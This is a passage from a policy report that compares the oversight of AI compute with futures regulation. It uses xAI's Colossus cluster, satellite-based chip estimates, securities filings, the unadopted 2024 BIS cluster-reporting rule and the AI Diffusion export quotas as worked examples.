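Two companies can pay very different amounts for the same GPU capacity without knowing it, as Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, said when CME announced the contracts. A futures market would give them a common reference price and show what traders expect rents to be up to three years ahead. A regulator could see from a sharp rise in the price for the next few months that GPUs were becoming scarce. A growing gap between B200 and H100 prices would suggest that customers were moving to newer chips.

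These signals would not show the cause. The index could rise because one developer took over a rental company's whole fleet, because a thousand small customers did the renting, or because chip deliveries were delayed. A very large purchase directly from Nvidia might hardly affect on-demand rents if it had been planned years before.

The market would also show how much companies want to hedge. If it grew large enough for the CFTC's *Commitments of Traders* report, the public could see the combined positions of the large traders. The market would have to grow a great deal to represent the industry. The economist Federico Bandi, whose estimate the CFTC cites, values the services of the world's AI compute at $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. At $3 an hour, 100,000 contracts for each month of a year would cover $2.6 billion of rent, less than 1 percent of the lower figure.

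Supporters of the market want it to make compute cheaper to finance. Don Wilson, DRW's founder, expects hedging tools to reduce capital costs and make AI companies more competitive, according to Kutler. Lenders are more willing to finance GPUs if the borrower has locked in the rent those GPUs will earn. The futures market could therefore help companies build larger fleets, and lenders might require hedges that would bring more of those companies into the CFTC's reports. Companies that can buy chips without borrowing would still have no reason to appear there.

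## xAI's Colossus: how a private training cluster was bought and noticed

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, built one of the world's largest training clusters without using a futures market. It raised money from investors, bought Nvidia accelerators and installed them in a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Outsiders learned about the cluster, called Colossus, mainly from Musk's own posts and from the gas turbines that powered it.

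### From 100,000 chips to 1.7 gigawatts

On September 2, 2024, Musk announced that xAI had just brought 100,000 H100s online, 122 days after starting work. He expected Colossus to double in size within months, partly with 50,000 of Nvidia's newer H200s, which xAI did not yet have, according to Fortune (2024). Some of the cluster was probably running earlier. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Colossus 1* that about a quarter of the chips were working by August 11, and the newsletter measuredai dates the launch to July in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*.

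In 2025 xAI began building a second site nearby, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* tracks. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for both sites. IT power is the power the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling.

| Date | Site | Chips added | IT power of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100s | 139 megawatts |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 50,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s | 278 megawatts |
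| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 30,000 B200s | 340 megawatts |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB200s | 239 megawatts |
| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB300s | 490 megawatts |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | at least 220,000 GB300s | 946 megawatts |

That makes about 670,000 chips by June 2026. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had acquired xAI in February. SpaceX reported 1.7 gigawatts of "nameplate" compute at the end of September (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand*, 2026). If all the chips outside Colossus 1 draw about 2 kilowatts each, as the GB300s do, that is roughly 930,000 chips. In October SpaceX set a target of at least 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027 (Cape Fear Advisors, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, 2026).

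Nvidia made the chips, and the server manufacturer Supermicro helped build the first cluster. Investors paid for much of it. xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024 from backers including Valor Equity Partners, according to Converge Digest.

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus from June 2026, helps to date the purchase. It puts capital spending on AI at $463 million in 2023, $5.6 billion in 2024 and $12.7 billion in 2025. At $25,000 each, the 2023 figure would have paid for fewer than 19,000 H100s. xAI therefore probably paid for most of the first 100,000 in the eight months before Musk's announcement, though it could have ordered them earlier.

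SpaceWar reported that SpaceX is due to pay about $20.2 billion to lease some of its compute from Valor, whose head, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. Under such a lease, one company owns the equipment and another decides what runs on it.

### What outsiders could learn, and when

A satellite image from April 24, 2024, shows a new road at the Electrolux factory. Fortune reported that xAI did not choose the site until June, but Musk's figure of 122 days puts the start of work around the beginning of May. The image fits Musk's account better, so the choice probably became public in June. Nobody could have inferred from the road that the site would hold 100,000 accelerators. Epoch AI worked out the timeline later, partly from 2025 documents.

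Electricity was a better clue, but anyone who relied on the utility's records of the factory's grid connection would have missed almost the whole cluster. That connection supplied only 8 megawatts, according to the Wikipedia article *Colossus (supercomputer)*. Epoch AI's figures imply that each H100 at Colossus needed about 1.4 kilowatts of IT power, or nearly 2 kilowatts with cooling and other overheads, so 8 megawatts was enough for about 4,000 H100s.

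xAI applied to install more than a dozen temporary gas turbines. It used models of 2.5 and 16 megawatts, so twelve turbines could power anywhere from 15,000 to 99,000 H100s, depending on the mix. In April 2025, advocacy groups published aerial images of 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 megawatts. By the same arithmetic, that is enough for about 217,000 H100s, and Colossus had about 200,000 chips at the time. The match is partly luck, because some of the turbines may have been spares and the site also drew power from the grid.

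Local sources added detail about the site, though little about the chips. The researcher Lockwood's notes on Colossus cite a 2024 fact sheet about xAI and the Memphis utility, a report that xAI had bought a million-square-foot property, and news of a threatened lawsuit over the turbines. xAI's suppliers were more precise but less independent. Supermicro sponsored Kennedy's published tour, *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, which repeated the figures of 100,000 GPUs and 122 days.

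| Date | Source | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | satellite image of a new road | no indication |
| September 2024 | Musk's announcement | 100,000 H100s |
| April 2025 | aerial images of turbines | about 217,000, by the calculation above |
| September 2025 | count by the research firm SemiAnalysis | about 230,000 at Colossus 1 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic's announcement that it would rent Colossus 1 | over 220,000 |
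| May 2026 | SpaceX's prospectus | 110,000 in each of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 |

The September 2025 count comes from Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*. It is within about 5 percent of Anthropic's figure, but it may depend on what Musk had already posted about the mix of chips.

The delay between purchase and public knowledge varied by batch of chips. For the first 100,000, it was probably less than eight months from payment, and no more than a few weeks from first use. Musk announced the 50,000 H200s before xAI had them. The first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 were running by October 2025, and SpaceX's prospectus confirmed the number seven months later, although Musk's posts and satellite images had already suggested it. By comparison, a futures broker must report a large position by the next morning.

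This record probably makes private clusters look easier to detect than they are. Musk wanted investors, customers and engineers to know how big Colossus was. If a company preferred secrecy, outsiders would have only the physical evidence.

### Counting chips from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data center indicates how much computing goes on inside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group turns this into an estimate. Its analysts find sites through news reports, company announcements and permits, then buy high-resolution satellite images. They identify the type of cooling and count the units and fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gives the capacity of each unit. Then

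IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × 1.14).

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, and the factor of 1.14 for equipment outside the AI servers.

On September 8, 2025, an image of Colossus 2 showed 121 air-cooled chillers, which Epoch AI judged sufficient for about 200 megawatts. A B200 uses about 1.9 kilowatts including its share of the server, so the formula gives about 92,000 chips. SpaceX later disclosed 110,000, so an analyst could have come within 20 percent of the true number about six weeks before Epoch AI believes the cluster was running. The first sign of construction, an image of land clearing, dates from almost eight months before the cluster was running.

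The type of chip matters as much as the power. The same 200 megawatts could run about 144,000 H100s. That would be more chips but much less compute, because Epoch AI counts each B200 in these servers as about 2.5 H100s. When analysts do not know the type, they infer it from estimates of which chips the company recently bought.

Even an official chip count can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 combines two B200 GPUs, so "110,000 GB200 processors" could mean 110,000 GPUs or 220,000. Epoch AI assumes the smaller number, since people in the industry usually count single GPUs. SpaceX's figure of 210 megawatts for the cluster supports this, because it works out to about 1,900 watts per processor, which is too little for two B200s.

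Epoch AI warns that a site's true cooling capacity could be as little as half its estimate or as much as double. Where it had another figure for comparison, its model's estimates were closer, at 77 to 118 percent of that figure, though Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those cases. It believes that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2 in September 2025, that would mean between 66,000 and 129,000 chips.

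Mistakes about equipment can produce larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an impossible figure of 1.5 gigawatts for the building. Its estimate for Colossus 1 fell from the equivalent of 276,000 H100s to 209,000 in September 2025 because xAI had removed some chillers while installing cooling towers. The estimate returned to 276,000 in November. SemiAnalysis counted all 230,000 chips that September, so the dip probably reflects the cooling work, not a change in the number of chips.

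Some sites are very hard to detect. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious external fans, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI also expects to miss many sites below 100 megawatts, enough to power about 50,000 H100s. As of December 3, 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. A buyer who wanted to avoid notice could split a purchase among several smaller buildings, much as a trader can split a position among seven brokers and stay below the reportable level at each.

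Air permits can fill some of these gaps. Data centers normally need one for their backup generators, and the permit lists the number of generators and their capacity. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, but at the largest AI data centers it is increasingly much lower. Thermal images from drones can help show whether a site is operating, but not how many chips it contains.

All of this takes money and skill, and the results are not always public. SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI publishes its estimates for free, but no law requires anyone to let its analysts check them.

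### What securities filings disclose

When xAI built Colossus, it was a private company with no obligation to publish accounts. That changed after SpaceX bought xAI and prepared to sell shares to the public. SpaceX sent the SEC a confidential draft prospectus on March 30, 2026 (SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026)) and published a version on May 20. About 20 months after Musk announced the first cluster, the public learned what xAI had spent on AI in 2024.

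The most useful figure in the prospectus is the "nameplate compute draw," the number of GPUs installed multiplied by the power each one uses. SpaceX put it at 1.0 gigawatt on March 31, 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites, based on an image taken a week later, total 830 megawatts of IT power. The two measures are defined slightly differently, but the gap is well within Epoch AI's usual error, which is good evidence that analysts can estimate a cluster's size from images.

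Chip counts are harder to infer from contracts. In May 2026 the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026) gives the price and term but not the number of GPUs. Google's deal with SpaceX specifies 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month, according to *SpaceX* by robonomics. At Google's price per GPU, Anthropic's payments would cover about 149,000 GPUs. Yet Anthropic had announced that it was getting more than 220,000 at Colossus 1 alone, many of them older and presumably cheaper chips.

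A company can also choose some of what it publishes. An earlier draft of SpaceX's prospectus gave $2.7 million per megawatt as the cost of building the first two clusters at Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. The June version replaced the figure with a statement that costs were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks." Epoch AI assumes construction costs of $12 million per megawatt, so the deleted figure could have improved its estimates.

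Anthropic filed its own prospectus in October. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure. The agreements with SpaceX had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. Nobody could work out from the total how many accelerators Anthropic was using, because it uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and its contracts last one to 20 years.

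Suppliers' filings are not much more specific. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that Anthropic's two largest compute deals, with Google and Amazon, appeared in the suppliers' filings only as part of larger totals. Its smaller deal with SpaceX was easier to see.

Listed companies have good reason to be accurate, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. But the SEC does not vouch for the figures, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) has the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. After listing, a company reports every quarter, which is enough for investors but slow for anyone tracking a cluster such as Colossus 2, which nearly doubled in size in the three months after March 2026.

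### Colossus and the Hunts' silver

The Hunts bought standard contracts through clearing brokers, which reported the large accounts to the CFTC, whereas xAI bought its chips directly from suppliers under private contracts. Those suppliers knew what they had sold, as a bullion dealer does, but unlike clearing brokers, they did not have to guarantee xAI's position or report it every day.

A futures contract also has a delivery month, when the strictest limits apply, but Colossus had no equivalent. xAI installed chips in batches as it obtained them and could start training on one batch while it waited for the next.

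Margin calls brought down the Hunts once the price of silver fell. A company that had paid for its chips in full would face no margin call if the price of an H100 halved, and no regulator could make it sell some by demanding a larger deposit.

Borrowing and leasing bring back some of that pressure. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own compute commitments remain. If its revenue fell sharply, it might have to give up capacity. But its creditors and suppliers would make that decision, and they want to be paid and have no particular interest in a smaller cluster, so the chips would keep running for somebody else. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel their contract with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX could then rent the same GPUs to another developer.

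A position limit on chips, had one existed, would probably not have stopped xAI. xAI wanted accelerators to train its Grok models, much as a manufacturer wants silver for its products, and such commercial users can get hedge exemptions. But these are the buyers who should concern anyone worried about what a large cluster could produce.

Its power use made Colossus easier to notice than the Hunts' bullion, since 100,000 H100s need almost 200 megawatts when they are working, while silver bars in a Zurich vault need none. The need for power also gave local officials some leverage, because xAI had to get an air permit for its turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, argued that the number of turbines called for a stricter permit, and it appealed the one xAI received. The dispute was about pollution, so a cluster with a cleaner power supply would have avoided it.

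For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI thinks it may have done this to get faster approval. If so, xAI did what Amaranth did in 2006, when it moved its natural gas position to an exchange with looser rules.

Satellite images cannot show who controls the chips. In May 2026 Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1's capacity through a contract, and Epoch AI's next image of the site showed no major changes. Futures rules aggregate the positions a trader owns or controls. At Colossus the owner and the controller can be different companies, since SpaceX owns chips that Anthropic uses and leases other capacity from Valor. A rule that counted only owners would have attributed Colossus 1 to SpaceX even while Anthropic was using all of it.

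## The 2024 US proposal to make owners report large clusters

The US government came close to requiring owners of clusters like Colossus to report them. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on very large clusters. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export-control agency, proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly filings. The proposal, which BIS never adopted, is the closest counterpart to large-trader reporting that any government is known to have drafted for compute.

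### Two definitions of a cluster

The order (Federal Register, 2023) required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the requirement covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter," with networking of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The machines also had to be "transitively connected," meaning linked to each other directly or through other machines.

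In its proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), BIS changed this definition by raising the required networking speed to over 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. The cluster had to exceed 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity." The phrase "without sparsity" excludes a doubled speed that Nvidia also advertises, which its chips reach only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that they can skip. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations.

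The higher networking speed threshold would have excluded some older clusters. H100 clusters usually give each chip a 400-gigabit connection, while clusters of the previous generation often used 200-gigabit connections. But BIS did not specify whether to measure the speed per chip, per server or per cable.

### Converting the threshold into chips

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, so the threshold works out to

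10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips.

At 8-bit precision, about 51,000 chips are enough to reach the threshold. Biden's executive order didn't specify a precision. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out this gap the week he signed it, and suggested that 16-bit was the most likely reading because AI companies usually report performance that way. The rule BIS proposed a year later didn't specify a precision either.

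When BIS published the proposal, xAI had 100,000 H100s in its Colossus cluster. Whether Colossus crossed the threshold depended on the precision used to measure it. The cluster was about 1,100 chips below the threshold at 16-bit precision but almost twice the threshold at 8-bit. If the rule had been in force, xAI would probably have had to report either way, because it planned to double the cluster within months.

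The GB300, which xAI was installing in 2026, performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a cluster can reach the same threshold with far fewer chips.

| Chip | Chips needed at 16-bit | Chips needed at 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 51,000 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 20,000 |

The GB300 is even faster at 4-bit precision, which developers have begun to use for training. If the threshold counted 4-bit operations, fewer than 10,000 chips would be enough to exceed it.

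### How a fixed threshold ages

In September 2024 the threshold was about equal to the computing power of all of Colossus. By June 2026 the second site, Colossus 2, had about eleven times as much, based on Epoch AI's chip counts and the 16-bit rate. SpaceX's target of 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would provide more than 160 times the threshold if the company used only GB300s.

A limit set as a share of supply, like the CFTC's limit of a quarter of deliverable silver, grows with the market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world's AI chips are equivalent to 2 million H100s when a government writes its rule and 20 million a few years later. A reporting threshold of 5 percent would rise from 100,000 H100s to 1 million. A developer could then build a cluster equivalent to 900,000 H100s, nine times the original threshold, without reporting it.

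A threshold set as a share of total compute would therefore suit a government worried about market power better than one worried about capability. It would also require a reliable estimate of that total, which BIS could not have made without reports from smaller owners.

The order told the Commerce Department to update the threshold regularly, but people disagreed about whether it should rise or fall. BIS expected more companies to cross it as AI spread and suggested that updates might limit how many did, which implies a higher threshold. MIRI (2024), a research nonprofit concerned about the dangers of highly capable AI, thought the thresholds might need to fall. In its comment on the rule, it estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months.

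If that rate had continued, about 4,000 H100s could do in December 2026 what took 101,000 when Biden signed the order. This is a rough extrapolation, and a threshold that low would require many more owners to file. But crossing the BIS threshold would only have triggered a report, as crossing the CFTC's reportable level does. Setting a reportable level too low creates unnecessary paperwork, while setting it too high leaves the government unaware of clusters it wants to know about.

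The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) argued for thresholds based on performance, because a model trained with less compute can be more dangerous than one trained with more. That is a fair criticism of compute as a measure of a model's risk, and MIRI also called that measure imperfect. But nobody can test a cluster for dangerous abilities until someone has trained a model on it.

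### Four filings a year

Companies would have emailed notices to BIS by January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15, covering their activities that quarter and their plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to supply anything missing from a filing and seven days to clarify an answer.

If these dates had applied in 2024, xAI's notice would have been due on July 15. By Musk's timeline, that was about ten weeks after work on Colossus began and seven weeks before he announced the cluster. BIS might have had detailed answers by late August. Quarterly reporting is much slower than futures reporting, but a cluster takes months to build, so a notice could still reach BIS before the chips were running. The rule also covered plans, which the CFTC's daily position reports do not.

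MIRI supported the quarterly schedule but wanted companies to file an extra report within about a business week of any unplanned decision to train a model above the threshold. Otherwise, companies would have an incentive to start risky training runs just after filing.

The proposal was less clear about clusters that already existed. The order covered possession of a cluster, but the rule's text covered only "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported.

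BIS had partly answered this in its introduction to the rule, where it said that companies with nothing new to report could file a simple notice saying so. Read literally, though, the rule let a company report a cluster once, affirm for the next seven quarters that it had no new activity, and then stop filing while the cluster ran at full capacity. The CFTC, by contrast, receives a report every day that a trader's position remains above the reportable level.

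The rule's list of questions had a similar gap, since it did not require BIS to ask where a cluster was or how many chips it contained. All four topics on the list concerned AI models and their risks, including training plans, the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the results of safety tests. BIS could also ask about other topics.

MIRI recommended adding clusters as a fifth topic. It suggested asking for the number and type of chips, the connections between them, power use, planned expansions and major customers. It also wanted companies to identify the buyers of any hardware they had sold in the past six months, which would have helped BIS track chips between owners.

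### Comparison with the silver reports

| | CFTC reports on silver futures | BIS proposal for clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | the broker, and the trader on request | the company with the cluster |
| When | by 9 a.m. on the next business day | four times a year |
| Reporting threshold | 150 contracts in one account | over 10^20 operations per second in one cluster |
| What is added together | everything a trader owns or controls | connected machines |
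| Routine check | each broker's total, supplied by the exchange | none |

The most important difference from futures reporting is that BIS would have depended on the company that owned the cluster to file. It would have had no counterpart to the futures broker, and nobody else would have had to file a report that could contradict the company's.

BIS had the legal power to check compliance because the Defense Production Act, the law behind the rule, lets the government inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony. But the proposal included no schedule of inspections, and officials would have no obvious reason to start one if a company never mentioned its cluster.

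The penalties were also small. According to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), failing to report could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine was less than half the price of one H100, so the threat of prison would have mattered more to executives. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, knowingly filing a false report with the CFTC can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison.

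Like the rules for silver futures in 1979, the proposal would have required reports but set no limits. BIS could not have used it to stop a company from building a cluster. Mayer Brown expected the reports to inform later regulation, but no threshold in the proposal would have required officials to respond to them.

### Whose cluster is it?

The CFTC adds up a trader's positions wherever they are, but BIS's proposed rule, like the order, had no procedure for adding up a company's separate clusters. A company could own many unconnected clusters just below the threshold and report none of them.

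The two definitions differed on linked sites. Suppose a developer has 60,000 H100s in each of two data centers and connects them with fast fiber. Under the order's definition, these would have been two clusters, both too small to report. Under BIS's wording, they would probably have been one cluster of 120,000, although a company could have argued that "data center networking" meant only connections inside a building. BIS's version was better because developers can train one model across several sites.

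Companies would have found it harder to avoid reporting by sharing ownership of a cluster. If two companies each owned half of a connected cluster of 120,000 H100s, the cluster would still have exceeded the threshold, and both companies could have had to report it.

The proposal was less clear about leases. If an investment firm bought 120,000 H100s and leased them to a developer, much as SpaceX leases some of its compute from Valor, the firm would have acquired the cluster and the developer would have come into possession of it. If both filed, BIS could have matched the reports by location. But the proposal did not make either one responsible for reporting, so each might have left it to the other.

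A customer who rents chips through a cloud service probably does not possess them, so the cloud company would have reported the cluster, and BIS would have had to ask who was using it. The customer would have filed its own notice only if it planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations. MIRI wanted cloud companies to provide information even on customers below the reporting threshold, because a developer might divide its work among several providers to avoid detection.

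The proposed rule also left a gap for foreign-owned clusters. It covered American companies and their foreign branches, so a US company's cluster in Norway could count, but it seems to have left out subsidiaries incorporated abroad. A foreign company that directly owned a cluster in Texas may also have been exempt, because the part of the definition based on location referred to individuals.

### Industry objections

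BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each for 15 companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said its members considered the estimate too low, since a report would involve computing, safety-testing, business and legal teams, and it wanted annual filings. Two papers from technology trade associations, CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) and SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), asked for reports once or twice a year. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions.

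The companies probably knew better than BIS how long reporting would take, but even at ten times BIS's estimate, each would have needed fewer than two full-time employees. That is a small expense for the owner of a cluster whose H100s alone cost about $2.5 billion, at $25,000 each. SIIA worried about the burden on start-ups, though few start-ups could afford a cluster that size.

Annual filings would also have left gaps in the notice of future plans. If a company reported once a year and described only the next six months, it could plan and build a cluster in the following six months, before its next report was due. Companies can expand clusters that quickly, as Colossus 2 nearly doubled in size in three months.

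The associations had a stronger case on security. BIS would have collected details of the country's most powerful clusters and models by email. SIIA warned that emailing an encrypted file and its password separately gives little protection if somebody breaks into the inbox, and suggested a secure website instead. MIRI also considered the information extremely sensitive, but argued that BIS should therefore protect it better rather than collect less.

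The Defense Production Act already barred BIS from publishing a company's information unless the president decided that keeping it secret would harm national defense. The public would therefore have learned no more about a particular cluster from these reports than it learns about a particular trader from the CFTC's reports. The trade groups also wanted an explicit exemption from public-records requests.

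CCIA and SIIA also asked for a consistent method of counting operations and recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Those principles concern the compute used to train a model, so they would not by themselves have settled which precision to use for a cluster.

### A law for defense supplies

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to make sure American industry could supply the military. It lets the president demand reports and records "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the Act, including to study industry's capacity to support national defense. BIS therefore justified the rule by citing the armed forces' need for AI. It argued that officials had to know which companies could build advanced models, whether those models were reliable enough for military products, and how adversaries might misuse them.

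BIS had already used the Act to send a mandatory survey, on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning advanced models. The proposed rule would have turned this one-time survey into regular reporting and extended it to companies that owned large clusters but built no models.

The Act also contains something closer to a position limit on physical goods. Under the U.S. Code's *Hoarding of designated scarce materials* (2018), nobody may accumulate a material that the president has designated as scarce, either "in excess of the reasonable demands of business, personal, or home consumption" or to resell it above the market price. According to the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, a willful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The original Act included this ban, almost three decades before the Hunts' main silver purchases.

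The Act defines materials broadly enough that accelerators would probably qualify, but no president appears to have designated them. Even if a president did, the ban would do little to restrain a company like xAI. A developer that trains models on its chips can say that they meet the reasonable demands of its business, much as a silver refiner can get a hedge exemption. The ban would apply more clearly to a speculator who stored accelerators for resale, but those idle chips would pose little risk of producing a dangerous model.

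### After the revocation

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The BIS rule's entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies, still lists it as proposed (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). As of December 2026, no general federal rule appears to require the owner of a large private cluster to report it.

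The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports, but the Defense Production Act still gives the government the power to demand them. BIS still surveys industries. In November 2026, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 companies involved in additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America. A president could probably order a new survey of cluster owners without a new law.

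That power is temporary, however. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions of the Act that do not expire, and this power is not among them. The other provisions were due to expire on September 30, 2026, but Congress extended them to December 11 in a stopgap spending law, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*.

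A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the bill would also raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000, about the price of four H100s. The Act lapsed for part of October and November 2025, and a reporting rule based on it might have been unenforceable during that time. The law behind the CFTC's daily reports does not need renewal every few years.

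### Laws based on training compute

Other AI laws base their compute thresholds on the number of operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

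None of these thresholds measures how many chips a company holds. A cloud company could own a million chips and rent them all out without training a model of its own. One developer could train many models that each stayed below the threshold, and another could exceed it using only rented chips.

Under the European law, developers must record the compute and time used for training and give these figures to regulators on request, so regulators can roughly estimate the size of the cluster. Suppose a developer reports 5 × 10^26 operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The cluster's average rate was about 5.8 × 10^19 operations per second. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak, the cluster's peak rate was about 1.4 × 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to roughly 146,000 H100s.

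This estimate depends on the assumed 40 percent and covers only the chips used in that training run. A regulator could learn little from it about who owned those chips and nothing about the developer's other chips, so a developer could buy another 200,000 accelerators and still report the same figures.

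## Export quotas on accelerators and purchases through intermediaries

The US government has never capped how many accelerators a company may own domestically. Its export controls have come closest to a position limit. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion rule and published that January in the last week of the Biden administration, set quotas for most countries.

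BIS wanted the largest clusters to stay in places where it thought theft or diversion to China was unlikely. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could have bought chips without a license if they gave certain assurances. BIS would normally have refused sales to China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. All other countries, including Poland and India, would have had quotas.

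### The unit and the quotas

BIS counted chips by *total processing performance*, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number processed.

An H100 at 16-bit precision scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its score at 8-bit precision is the same, because the speed doubles and the number of bits halves. Multiplying by the number of bits therefore mostly solves the precision problem in the 2023 executive order. When a chip's score differs between precisions, the highest result counts. A GB300 scores about 60,000 at 4-bit precision, nearly as much as four H100s.

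The table converts the rule's main thresholds into H100s.

| Provision | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country allocation with security assurances from its government | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved company in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
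| Approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The country allocation covered all three years together. BIS would normally have approved licenses until a country used up its allocation and then refused them. Each application needed a firm purchase order, and a license generally lasted one year, so a company could not easily reserve part of the quota for chips it might want later. BIS planned to publish each country's running total, much as the CFTC publishes the combined positions of large traders.

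Small orders needed no license and did not count against the quota. The buyer had to certify that its purchases from all sellers would stay within the yearly limit, and the seller had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days of the export. BIS would have relied on the buyer's word for the total, as the CFTC does when a trader fills in Form 40, but it could have compared the certificates with shipping notices.

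### A Polish buyer near the quota

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule and, by December 2025, had licensed 44,000 H100s for Poland. A Polish cloud company then orders 8,000 more.

Already licensed: 44,000 × 15,800 = 695.2 million TPP

Still available: 790 million − 695.2 million = 94.8 million TPP, or 6,000 H100s

The order: 8,000 × 15,800 = 126.4 million TPP

The company is 2,000 chips over the quota. It could have bought about 1,700 of them under the small-order exemption, or waited for the Polish government to negotiate a larger quota. It could also have applied to become a *validated end user*, a data center company that BIS has approved after a security review. An approved company got its own allowance, which did not count toward Poland's. At the end of 2025 that allowance was 100,000 H100s, twice the quota for all of Poland's unapproved buyers.

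The strictest limits therefore applied to buyers BIS had not examined. A futures trader's limit doesn't shrink when somebody else buys, but companies shared the country quota. The Polish company ran out of quota mainly because of other companies' orders, and a rival that ordered first could have used all of it.

The allowance for approved companies was closer to a position limit, because it capped what one owner could hold in one country. BIS planned to raise it eightfold between early 2025 and 2027 to keep it about 12 months behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models. This was a third way to set a threshold, based on the largest clusters rather than a share of supply or a fixed amount. The schedule looked about right at first, since xAI had reached 100,000 H100s about 15 months before an approved company could have done so abroad. But it had fallen far behind by June 2026,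 when Colossus 2 had about 17.6 billion TPP even at its 16-bit rate, more than three times the 2027 allowance.

### Where approved companies could put their chips

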